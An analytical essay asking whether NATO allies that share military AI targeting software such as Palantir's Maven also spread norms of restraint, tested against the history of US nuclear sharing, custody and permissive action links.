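# Whether alliances that share military AI also spread norms for its responsible use

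## The question, the terms and the test

Members of military alliances have long supplied one another with weapons, training and intelligence, and a state that supplies a weapon sometimes also tries to set rules for how its ally may use it. The members of NATO, the alliance of thirty-two North American and European states, now also share artificial intelligence (AI) software that helps commanders find and choose targets. Many of the same governments have publicly promised to use military AI responsibly. Establishing that they made these promises is much easier than establishing that the promises, or the alliance itself, change what their armed forces do.

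Poland is a current example. On 27 November 2026 its defence ministry signed a five-year contract, worth about $300 million, for the US company Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026). Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to decide on. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system can come close to this. After conversations with Palantir representatives, Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the platform behind Maven allow so much automation that a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In its AI strategy, the Polish defence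 ministry also promises to act responsibly and safely, with full respect for ethics and the law, and a footnote ties that promise to NATO's 2021 AI strategy.

Suppose that some years from now, during a war, a Polish officer receives a list of targets from Maven and spends twenty minutes checking one of them for civilians before approving a strike. The check would look the same from the outside under any of four explanations. The officer may believe, as colleagues in other allied armies do, that a decent officer checks. The software may not pass the target on until a second person has signed. The Polish government may have ordered the checks because it feared that the United States would otherwise withhold updates. Or the Polish army may always have checked, regardless of Maven or any promise.

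### Norms, controls and bargains

Capability sharing means giving an ally weapons, software, data, training or access that adds to its military power. The state that provides the capability is the supplier, and the state that receives it is the recipient. A company can act as an intermediary, as Palantir does here, which leaves some doubt about whose rules come with the software. Sharing covers more than hardware. The *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists joint testing, research, personnel exchanges, data sharing, standardization and the alignment of policy. Only the alignment of policy is explicitly about rules, though a test or a standard can contain an implicit rule.

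The officer who checks because officers ought to check is following a use-restraint norm, which is a shared expectation that limits when, how or against whom armed forces may use a weapon. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". In this account, norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness". People who break a norm meet disapproval, and people who keep it meet praise or, once the norm is deeply accepted, no reaction.

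Nobody can create a norm just by announcing it. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of commercial cyber-espionage. The United States preached against it without creating a norm, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 states accepted the American position. Finnemore also separates norms from principles. A norm ties particular actors to particular behaviour, while a principle sets a goal and often leaves open who has to do what, which is one reason governments find principles easier to agree on.

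Much of the language on responsible military AI falls on the principle side of that line. The opening paragraph of REAIM (2026), the document from that year's summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, recognises that responsible use "can and should contribute to international peace and security", but doesn't require anyone in particular to act. The first measure in the Political Declaration of 2023, a US-led, non-binding statement on military AI and autonomy, is more definite because it names who should act. Under it, states should ensure that their military organizations adopt and implement the principles. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the measure with a commentary.

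A control is different in kind. The recipient obeys it because the weapon will not otherwise work. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, a military satellite service that runs on SpaceX's Starlink network, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones, as Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, wrote for Reuters. No Ukrainian commander had come round to a new view of what was proper. And a control serves whatever purpose its holder has, restraint or otherwise. (It was not even clear who the holder was. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) records that Kyiv blamed Washington, that Elon Musk of SpaceX said the US military decides the limits, and that President Trump said it was not him.)

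After the Starshield dispute, a Palantir executive, Louis Mosley, said that neither the company nor the US government could switch off the Maven system that NATO uses. The Polish ministry says its version will run on Polish military infrastructure without supplier access or remote shutdown. If both statements are accurate, neither the US government nor Palantir can enforce careful use of Maven in Poland by threatening to turn it off. Engineers could still build a limit into the software before delivery, such as a required second approval.

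The remaining case is the bargain, which a recipient keeps so that supplies continue. Missile stocks run down and software goes out of date, so a supplier that cannot switch a system off can still withhold replacements and updates. In practice, bargains and norms overlap. Finnemore observes that states may conform to a norm they dislike in order to keep their standing in a group, and treats this as ordinary norm-following. The best way to distinguish the two is probably by whether the recipient fears losing standing, as with a norm, or deliveries, as with a bargain. The distinction is blurry inside an alliance, since an ally that loses standing may well see its deliveries slow.

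### Five channels

Restraint could pass from one ally to another through at least five channels.

- A supplier can build a technical control into the weapon. A permissive action link, for instance, is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code that a higher authority holds.
- A supplier can attach conditions to supply. An end-use condition, the term of an arms transfer that covers what the recipient may do with the weapon, might allow a missile's use only in self-defence.
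- Allies can adopt shared procedures. If two air forces request strikes on the same form, and the form has a line for civilians nearby, staff in both have to fill in that line.
- Training and socialization can do the work, as people take on the expectations of those they study and serve with. Finnemore's civilian example is the US Telecommunications Training Institute, which teaches foreign officials to manage cyber problems and spreads professional norms as it does so.
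- Governments can make public pledges. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists forty-five endorsing states (states that have put their names to the non-binding text), twenty-four of them in NATO.

A lock is a control, and a supply condition is usually a bargain. Norms are more likely to be found in procedures, training and pledges. But a rule that starts as a control or a bargain can become a norm. Norms often grow out of repetition, as Finnemore notes of the engineers who settled on a common protocol for managing network devices because everybody kept using it. An air force may at first fill in the line about civilians only because the form requires it, but after twenty years it may think it improper to leave the line blank.

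Shared software could spread norms by standardising how officers work. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) reported that a key reason Poland chose Maven was its compatibility with NATO's systems. Officers who use the same screens and follow the same steps may come to agree on what a proper check looks like, though the standard they agree on might be lax.

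### The optimistic argument

Many people who work on allied AI policy think sharing the technology will spread good habits for using it. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed senior officials in Brussels and describe a common view among experts there that NATO members' investment in military innovation will steer the use of new technologies toward liberal democratic values and human rights. Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research group, wrote that the norms of the AI Partnership for Defense would probably shape global standards. The forum then had thirteen member states, including the United States, Israel and Japan.

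Spelled out, the argument needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

The American record gives some support to the claim that the supplier holds the norm. CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* recounts that the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, then made "responsible AI" its framework for putting them into practice, including in work with allies. By Finnemore's standard, though, a department's principles become a norm only when the people who choose targets expect each other to follow them.

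A weapon can change hands without any rule attached, so a transfer spreads a norm only if something in the sale, the software or the training conveys it. The February 2023 text of the Political Declaration, reprinted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, says only that endorsing states should discuss how to apply its practices to their exports of military AI. However, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), European governments assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would continue to comply with the principles the allies had agreed.

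A recipient needs both the will and the ability to adopt the norm. Mahoney argues in *Shared Responsibility* that a coalition can uphold the laws of war only as far as its least capable members are able and willing to. An army with few lawyers and nobody who can test a targeting model may sincerely accept the norm and still fail to act on it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that international norms always work through domestic institutions, so two recipients can accept the same wording but act on it differently.

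One test of whether a norm has spread is whether it survives when allies' interests diverge. Agreement on restraint is weak evidence while restraint suits everyone. ICDS describes a divergence already under way, in which the second Trump administration, driven by competition with China, set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and put speed first. This also casts doubt on the premise that the supplier holds the norm. Three quarters of NATO's members appear on Spain's list of endorsing states, but Poland and the United States, where Maven comes from, do not. If the recipients are now more attached to the norm than the supplier is, the optimistic argument is wrong about the direction in which norms spread, at least for this norm.

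### Three rival explanations

Even where allies that share AI also behave with restraint, the sharing may not be the reason.

One rival explanation is a selection effect. States that already intend to be careful have little to lose by pledging to be careful, so the signatories would look restrained even if the pledge did nothing. Alliances can create the same false appearance of influence, because NATO chooses its members, and suppliers choose their customers, partly by how they expect them to behave.

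Another is mere dependence, in which the recipient changes its conduct only because of a control or a bargain, and would change back if it found another source of arms. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, told reporters that the Maven contract would deepen Poland's dependence on the United States. Someone who wants restraint might find that reassuring, but the restraint would last only as long as the dependence.

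The most uncomfortable alternative is that alliances spread permissive practice. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), distinguishes a logic of "capability acceleration", in which states field AI quickly to get ahead of competitors, from a logic of "responsible use", in which safeguards come before adoption. Norm theory gives no reason to expect responsible use to prevail. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that every norm looks good to those who promote it, and that slavery too once rested on a belief that it was appropriate.

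NATO already shows small signs of a norm of speed. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* profiles Colonel Arnel David, the US officer in charge of spreading Maven through the alliance. All thirty-two members have access to NATO's Maven system, but David is struggling with mid-ranking officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. "That thinking is dangerous," the colonel says. Finnemore and Sikkink tell researchers to look for this kind of disapproval, here aimed at people who hang back, when they want to detect a norm. One officer's remark is weak evidence, and people can adopt a tool quickly and still use it with care. But allies can learn haste as well as restraint through training.

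### What evidence would separate them

Four kinds of evidence can help decide between the explanations: how states behaved before and after a pledge or transfer, how comparable states that did not join behaved, how states acted when restraint was against their interests, and what recipients do when the supplier changes its position. The explanations predict different results on some of these tests, but not all.

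| Explanation | Before and after | Comparable states that did not join | When restraint is costly | When the supplier drops its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The norm spread | Conduct becomes more restrained | They show less change | Restraint mostly holds, and breaches bring justifications | The recipient keeps its restraint |
| Selection | No change | They behave much the same | Each state follows its older habits | The recipient keeps its restraint |
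| Dependence | More restraint while supplies matter | States with the same supplier and no pledge behave the same | Restraint holds where the supplier can see or punish | Restraint lapses |
| Permissive practice spread | Conduct becomes less restrained | They stay more careful | Restraint gives way | Restraint loosens further |

If a recipient stays careful after its supplier has stopped caring, that is good evidence against dependence. It doesn't rule out selection, because a state that was always careful would do the same. A change in conduct after a pledge is evidence against selection but not against dependence. A convincing case for the optimists therefore needs at least two of these results together.

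Each kind of evidence is also hard to collect. To compare conduct before and after, researchers have to measure what forces do separately from what they profess, as Finnemore and Sikkink insist. Otherwise, they would be using the norm to explain behaviour that is their only evidence for it. For AI targeting, useful measures would include how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject a recommendation, but armed forces seldom publish either. Because the software did not exist earlier, the baseline has to be how the same force chose targets without it.

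Few states are comparable, and "joining" can mean either taking the system or signing the pledge. Fox and Lion reports that France and Germany opted out of Maven and that France built its own system, Arcadia, yet both countries endorsed the A Coruña document. Poland bought Maven but is not on the list of endorsers. This contrast is a promising but imperfect way to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the pledge. If all thirty-two members have access to the alliance's version, French and German officers may use Maven at NATO headquarters whatever their governments chose for their national forces.

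Cases where following a norm would mean giving up a military advantage matter because most restraint requires little sacrifice. An army that declines to bomb a target it had no wish to bomb has not shown that a norm restrained it. A commander who passes up a useful strike provides better evidence, as does a government that breaks the rule and then feels it has to explain. Finnemore and Sikkink cite American explanations of why the United States had to keep using landmines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against the mines, there would have been nothing to explain. Such an explanation is evidence that a norm exists, but not that the norm protected anyone from mines.

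A change in the supplier's policy is the closest thing to an experiment, because it removes one possible cause of the recipient's conduct and leaves much else unchanged. If Washington stops asking for careful use and an ally still checks targets for twenty minutes at a time, the ally cannot be doing so for fear of losing American supplies. A supplier that tightens its rules provides a less useful test, since the recipient could be complying out of conviction or just prudence. An ally that still follows the old rules in the first months after a change may only be slow to rewrite its manuals, because doctrine, training courses and contracts stay in force for years after the policy behind them ends.

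## Nuclear sharing since 1943: consent, custody, locks and guidelines

The United States has changed the terms on which it shares nuclear weapons several times since 1943, so the nuclear record is a good place to look for restraint that lasts after the supplier no longer wants it. For more than four years from 1943, Britain had a formal right to stop the United States, the stronger ally, from using the bomb.

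### Consent, 1943–1950

US President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It pooled the two countries' work on an atomic bomb under the British code name Tube Alloys. In Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, the two governments agreed never to use the weapon against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to tell any other country about it unless both consented.

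The consent clause was part of a bargain, an unusual one because the clause restricted the stronger side. In return, Churchill let the president decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain would get from atomic energy after the war, since the United States was carrying most of the burden of production. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, Arneson, later set out these terms for colleagues.

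Washington asked for British consent to use the bomb only once. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, the British military representative in Washington, warned London that the Americans would soon need to know its views on using the bomb. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, discussed what form the consent should take, and Churchill initialled a text on 1 July. Wilson delivered it three days later at the Pentagon to the Combined Policy Committee, which ran the joint project. The committee's secretaries, Bundy and Makins (1945), recorded this in a few lines of *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. The committee "took note" that both governments agreed, then moved on to other business, including what Truman should tell Stalin. Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima* that the consent covered Hiroshima,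 Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

Historians have offered two main explanations for why there was so little fuss. The official British historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought the British knew they were too weak to do more than approve an American decision, and hoped that agreeing readily would secure cooperation after the war. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein put more weight on Churchill's wish to have the bomb as a counter to the Soviet Union, which gave him no reason to object. Hymans thinks both accounts wrongly treat Britain as a single actor.

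Anderson, the ambassador Lord Halifax, and Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, were among the few people who knew enough to have an opinion, and all three had reservations. Halifax, on his own initiative, suggested to the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that the Japanese be given forty-eight hours' warning. Cherwell told Churchill in March 1945 that it was too late to intervene in the American debate, but he trusted the Americans to make some proposal before they used the weapon. During 1944 British officials had tried to raise wartime use and postwar control with Washington together, and Churchill rebuffed them. He also kept the chiefs of staff and nearly all of the cabinet uninformed, and wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin when Anderson pleaded with him to tell more people.

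These officials objected to the manner of the bombing and the lack of diplomacy beforehand, but did not argue that the bomb should never be used. Still, if Hymans is right, Britain had the beginnings of a norm of restraint in using the bomb and a legal right it could use to press that norm on an ally. Nothing came of it because the one man who controlled the right did not share the norm.

The right lasted until January 1948. Senators on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, strongly disliked it and urged the State Department to get rid of it. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett told them that all such "embarrassing political provisions" were gone. The negotiation was mainly about uranium. Britain had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons, and its negotiators arrived with cabinet orders not to ship any of it. They eventually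 agreed to reduce the stockpile to what Britain currently needed and to let the United States have everything the Belgian Congo produced for two years. In exchange, Britain got limited technical information, on terms that Lovett thought "heavily loaded in our favor".

The consent clause was adopted as part of a trade and removed the same way. Nothing in Lovett's account suggests that American officials thought they owed a partner a say, or that they needed to justify taking it away. If a norm exists only when breaking it calls for an excuse, no norm of consent had formed on the American side.

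For about a day in December 1950, the United States and Britain had something closer to a norm. American troops were retreating in Korea, and Truman's answers at a press conference had left the impression that he might use the bomb against China. Clement Attlee, who had succeeded Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, flew to Washington. American officials had planned to make no commitment that would restrict the United States, but to stress the "desire and expectation to move in step with the British". On 7 December Truman went further and told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. The diplomat Philip Jessup made a single copy of the record, which has since been published as *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador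 at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950).

Truman's advisers were alarmed. The next day they took him out of the meeting and drafted weaker language for the joint communiqué, in which he said he hoped never to have to use the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged and, according to Jessup, kept it in their own. Both sides presumably went to this trouble over an unwritten remark because they thought a president's word to an ally might matter.

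### Custody on allied bases

By the late 1950s, allied aircraft carried American bombs, and Washington was now the one worried that someone else might decide to use them.

American law did not allow the government to give an ally a nuclear weapon, but it did allow many lesser forms of nuclear sharing, especially after Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act in 1958.

1. The two governments signed an agreement for cooperation, which let the United States pass on the secret information that allied crews needed for training. The agreement had to lie before Congress for a fixed period.
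2. A stockpile agreement settled where the weapons would be and who would look after them.
3. The ally acquired aircraft, missiles or guns that could deliver a nuclear weapon, and supplied the crews and most of the guards.
4. A small American detachment kept custody of the warheads.
5. In war, an authenticated release order would come down through the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the American general at the head of NATO's forces there. The custodians would hand over the weapons, and the ally's crews would fire or drop them.

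Dual-key control looked tidiest at the Jupiter missile sites in Italy and Turkey, which were within range of the Soviet Union. Each launch position had three upright missiles with warheads attached and targets set, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. An American officer in the launch van wore three keys, one for each missile. A second key stayed in a safe until an authenticated order came from SACEUR's headquarters. On paper, this arrangement let either government stop a launch, making it NATO's closest equivalent to the old Quebec clause.

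In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and advisers from the weapons laboratories visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, sent President Kennedy a summary in a letter in February 1961 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He warned of unauthorized use and accidents under a "fictional" system of custody. He also complained that nobody was properly coordinating NATO's targets with American and British ones, particularly on fallout.

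Holifield was blunter in a closed session the following year. According to the secret transcript (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), he told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become SACEUR, that custody had for all practical purposes passed to friendly nations. The committee worried about unstable governments, Communist infiltration and what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". At one base, the inspectors found that the link to SACEUR in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

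The best-known story from the trip comes from Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Many years later, in a film described in Burr's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014), Agnew said that German fighter-bombers stood armed on an airfield with one young American soldier guarding the bombs. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots came running out without orders. The soldier did not know, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. The details are hazier in the version in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, and the aircraft may have been Turkish.

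In April 1962 a team from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission visited ten allied sites to see what had improved, accompanied by State Department observers. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a report by one of the observers, concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves to the mated weapons", meaning those already attached to an aircraft or missile, whenever they felt the need. At the air force sites, the American custodians carried pistols for their own protection, did not control who entered, and relied on the ally's troops to deal with intruders.

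The Jupiters were a particular embarrassment because the Americans could not reach their own warheads unless allied crews lowered the missiles, and an emergency evacuation would have taken forty-five hours. The observer called American custody there "essentially symbolic", although Washington had assured the Soviet Union about two years earlier that its custody was "exclusive".

The observer's report describes the allies as serious and capable, and doesn't suggest they were plotting anything. It assumes only that a commander facing defeat "will, in time of crises for his command", use everything available. That is a fair explanation of why governments like locks, since a shared norm might well hold in peacetime but fail in a crisis, when it was needed.

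The same survey contains a small, encouraging sign that restraint can spread. American nuclear units had a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, and by 1962 the allied personnel on these bases were helping to enforce it, including against Americans. They may have just been following orders, but this is how a norm would look at an early stage.

Secrecy, however, kept the supplier from teaching its allies the practices it wanted them to learn. Permission to share secret data with allied crews usually lasted only as long as a training course, perhaps ninety days. After that, an American who saw an ally mishandling a weapon could tell him to stop, but needed new authority from Washington to explain what he was doing wrong.

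### What the locks could do

During the 1960 trip, Agnew raised the idea of an electronic lock with the master control in American hands, and the laboratories soon had a device. Kennedy took his first formal step in April 1961 with an order on securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use. The order is number 36 in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, which covers National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs), the documents that recorded presidential decisions. The main decision was NSAM 160 of 6 June 1962, which committed the government to buy permissive action links for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces.

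The supporting paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, survives with the order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It is a careful piece of work, mainly because Wiesner began by asking what the locks were for. He listed four possible aims, each harder than the one before:

- to stop a single deranged individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
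- to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in high tension or in battle
- to keep a weapon useless even if an organized group or a foreign power seized it

Existing precautions already partly met the first goal. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably meet the rest of it and would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops who held the weapons. He did not claim that locks would protect a weapon from seizure, since a thief with time could get around them. Only a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it would be safe from that, and none was ready. He noted that the legal question lay outside his review.

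The equipment was simple. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Where that lock didn't fit, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. For some bombs, short-range missiles and artillery shells, the plug would sit in a safe that could destroy its contents. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough to go forward with the infantry, would have no such protection for the time being. Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows that the government raised the programme to the highest national priority in March 1963.

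A PAL enforces exactly one thing, which is that nobody arms the weapon without the number. Everything else depends on who has it. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the number, down to the American custodian at the base, in which case the weapon would be no harder to use than before. Once somebody enters it, the lock has no further effect on the target, the size of the attack or the number of civilians nearby. It also works in one direction only. With the number in Washington, the United States could stop a West German squadron from using an American bomb, but a lock gave Bonn no means of stopping an American squadron. (An ally could always keep its own pilots on the ground, which is a real veto, though only over its own part.)

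Holifield's committee, which had first called for locks, thought Kennedy went too far. It had wanted locks on weapons that allies could get at, and thought that locking weapons wholly in American hands was needless and possibly dangerous. Lemnitzer agreed, arguing that a nuclear war would wreck communications and that American units might find themselves "disarmed in effect" because no headquarters was left to send the number that unlocked their weapons.

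The reason for locking all the weapons was partly diplomatic. Officials around Kennedy wanted to treat allied and American forces alike, and the committee complained about this too. It cited a recent case in which a restriction meant for allies ended up applying to American forces as well. The government had decided not to put two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons on allied alert aircraft, and then took them off American alert aircraft in Europe, apparently to avoid giving offense.

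Locks on Minuteman, the long-range missile based in the United States, involved no allies who might take offense, and in August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit them. The description of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) gives a pending feasibility study as the reason. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that the missiles had no locking codes until 1977. That fourteen-year wait for America's own most powerful weapons is hard to explain if its leaders had come to believe that every nuclear weapon should have a lock. PALs probably began as a way of managing allies and spread to American forces in Europe to avoid offending those allies. They may have become a general standard later.

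The trade-off at least seems to have worked for the allies. The locks reassured Congress and the White House, so the weapons could stay, and in larger numbers. Thousands of American nuclear weapons were in NATO Europe during the Cold War, according to Unredacted's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015). This control on use made wider sharing easier to accept, and safeguards that suppliers offer as a reason to hand over more could have the same effect.

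### Written guidelines and the argument over timing

Locks could keep a weapon from going off too soon or on the wrong person's orders, but they did not address the allies' disagreement over when the right person should give the order.

NATO ministers made a first attempt at written rules in Athens in May 1962. Under the Athens Guidelines, the United States and Britain undertook to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed. After an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack there would hardly be time to consult, and NATO would respond with nuclear weapons. In a full-scale conventional attack there might be time, and NATO would use nuclear weapons if it had to. The undertaking was much weaker than the consent clause of 1943. NATO had now adopted as policy something close to what Truman had told Attlee in person, which Truman's officials had tried to erase.

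Four months later Lemnitzer told Holifield's committee that no man could foresee the moment when it would be right to use nuclear weapons. To delay that moment, he wanted a minimum of about thirty divisions in the central sector of the front. NATO had a little over twenty-six. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was pressing each ally to stock enough supplies to fight for more than a week or ten days. When senators asked why the allies kept missing their targets, Lemnitzer answered partly that it is human nature to "let George do it". If NATO ran out of troops and shells after ten days, it would have to lose or use nuclear weapons, regardless of what had been written at Athens.

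Besides wanting to save money, the West German government, like the American one, favoured the kind of restraint that would protect its own people. A long conventional war would have been fought largely in Germany, so the West Germans saw little comfort in delaying nuclear use until the country was in ruins. They wanted Moscow to believe that nuclear weapons would be used early, because they thought this belief would prevent a war. But they did not want the weapons to explode on German soil. The Americans leaned towards using them later and on the battlefield, which would keep the war away from Soviet territory and so perhaps from American territory as well.

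NATO worked this out in the Nuclear Planning Group, which defence ministers set up in December 1966, partly to give West Germany a voice in nuclear affairs after plans for a jointly owned fleet of nuclear missiles had collapsed. The group was at first small enough for real discussion, and it asked its members to study particular problems. The British defence minister, Denis Healey, and his West German colleague, Gerhard Schröder, studied first use, and their paper became the basis of the Provisional Political Guidelines of 1969. Under these guidelines, NATO's first use of nuclear weapons would be limited and would serve the political purpose of persuading the Soviet leaders that they had misjudged NATO's will and should stop. Allies also agreed that any consultation should give special weight to the views of the countries most directly affected, above all the country where the weapons would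 land or the country they would come from.

The group took another seventeen years to agree on what to do if the first strike failed to stop the war. Its General Political Guidelines, approved at Gleneagles in Scotland in October 1986, dealt with later strikes as well as the first. They shifted the emphasis from the battlefield towards the attacker's territory, including the Soviet Union. This was much closer to the German position than to the American one of the 1960s.

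The consultation probably changed what allied ministers knew. People who had thought of small nuclear weapons as a cheap substitute for divisions had to look at studies of what a few dozen would do to a German province. Consultation also changed the text that the Americans were willing to sign. Its effect on American plans is harder to establish. The United States kept its own national war plan, the president kept the final decision, and no ally acquired a veto. The guidelines fit the definition of a use-restraint norm well, but no ally ever had to follow them to its own disadvantage, because the war never came. Nobody can know whether a president with an army in retreat would have spent an hour listening to the Germans, whose view was supposed to carry special weight.

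### West Germany's bomb

Where an ally did give up something it may have wanted, the evidence is better. West Germany had the money, the industry and a frightening neighbour, and it never built a nuclear weapon. (Strictly, this was restraint about owning the bomb. The arguments over why it held are the same as those about use.)

West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on German soil, as part of the settlement that brought the country into NATO. The promise covered only weapons made on German soil, and in 1957 and 1958 his government discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and ended it. West Germany did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, until November 1969, and ratified it in 1975.

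Gene Gerzhoy argued in the journal *International Security* in 2015 that West Germany stayed non-nuclear because of American coercion. He wrote that American leaders made their protection conditional on it, and that the threat to leave worked because West Germany could not defend itself alone. Other scholars stress reassurance. They argue that states with a credible guarantee, foreign troops on their soil and a share in nuclear planning have less reason to want a bomb, and West Germany had all three.

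The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both describe a bargain in which the American guarantee was conditional. The divisions that reassured Bonn were also a source of pressure, since the United States could withdraw them. On the coercive side, Lemnitzer's testimony adds that in 1962 the United States had what he called a complete veto over which allies could buy American missiles that carried nuclear warheads. He also recognized that allies might one day get around the veto by going to the British or the French.

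Britain and France count against reassurance as a full explanation. Both were in NATO and under American protection, yet both built bombs. Britain's case is also hard to explain by coercion. Arneson describes British leaders who had given up their own wartime work for the joint project, found after 1945 that the Americans would not share the results, and went ahead with reactors of their own. Withholding a capability from an ally may not restrain it and can instead create a second supplier, as it did with Britain.

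Neither account explains the timing very well. American pressure to sign the treaty was much the same in the summer and autumn of 1969, but the government in Bonn changed. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger's coalition had hesitated, and Willy Brandt's signed within about five weeks of taking office. Brandt and his colleagues saw the treaty as part of a wider policy of reconciliation with the East. A bargain had kept Germany's nuclear option closed for fifteen years, and now many of those in power did not think Germany should have nuclear weapons. This is what Finnemore and Sikkink would expect if international norms take effect through domestic politics.

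In 1990 the reunited Germany renounced nuclear weapons again, in the treaty that settled its borders and status. This was also a condition of unification, so it does not cleanly test whether dependence on American troops explains the renunciation. But that dependence fell sharply over the following years, and Germany kept to the renunciation. If dependence alone had sustained it, we would expect at least some serious attempt to revisit it in the 1990s.

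### Greece and Turkey, 1974

Events in Greece and Turkey also tested locks and custody. The colonels' revolt that Holifield had feared took place in Greece in April 1967, and American nuclear weapons stayed in the country. In July 1974 the Greek junta backed a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island, which brought two allies with American bombs on their airfields close to war.

By later accounts, American forces took the weapons off the alert aircraft in both countries and moved them into more secure storage. Neither Athens nor Ankara seems to have tried to stop them. When the Americans thought the danger was real, they evidently did not want to rely on PALs alone or on fifteen or more years of shared training and procedure, so they separated the pilots from the bombs. We can infer little from the episode about what Greek or Turkish officers believed. They may have considered nuclear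 use against an ally unthinkable, or they may never have had the chance to think about it.

### Sharing safety with rivals

If allies take up safety measures because they are allies, one would not expect to see such measures pass between enemies. Sometimes they have. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and later Russia and China, with cases in which it did not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the result. Two things mattered most, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A simple measure can pass between rivals with little contact. A complex one requires engineers to work together closely, and each side then risks giving away secrets about its own weapons. (Ding's argument has a bearing on proposals for permissive action links for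 AI, though software that anyone can copy may be a poor candidate for a lock.)

This suggests a more modest role for alliances, since a rival may also adopt a safeguard out of self-interest. Alliances provide the trust that complicated safeguards need, but even allies can trust each other too little, as the American instructors found when their ninety days ran out.

### The arrangement in 2026

Nuclear sharing continues on a much smaller scale. By recent outside estimates, about a hundred American bombs are in Europe, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States keeps custody and the codes, and the host countries provide the bases and, in most cases, the aircraft and pilots. Britain, which has its own nuclear submarines, announced in June 2025 that it would buy twelve American F-35A fighters and join the mission, so its pilots will again train to carry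 American bombs. The Nuclear Planning Group now includes every ally except France. Its senior advisory body, the High Level Group, met in Helsinki on 21 October 2026, three years after Finland joined the alliance (NATO, 2026).

The American side of the bargain has become less certain. Harvard's Belfer Center lists doubts about American security commitments among the strains on nuclear nonproliferation efforts. The possibility that allies might build their own nuclear weapons is again under discussion, and is the subject of *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026), an article in the *Washington Quarterly*.

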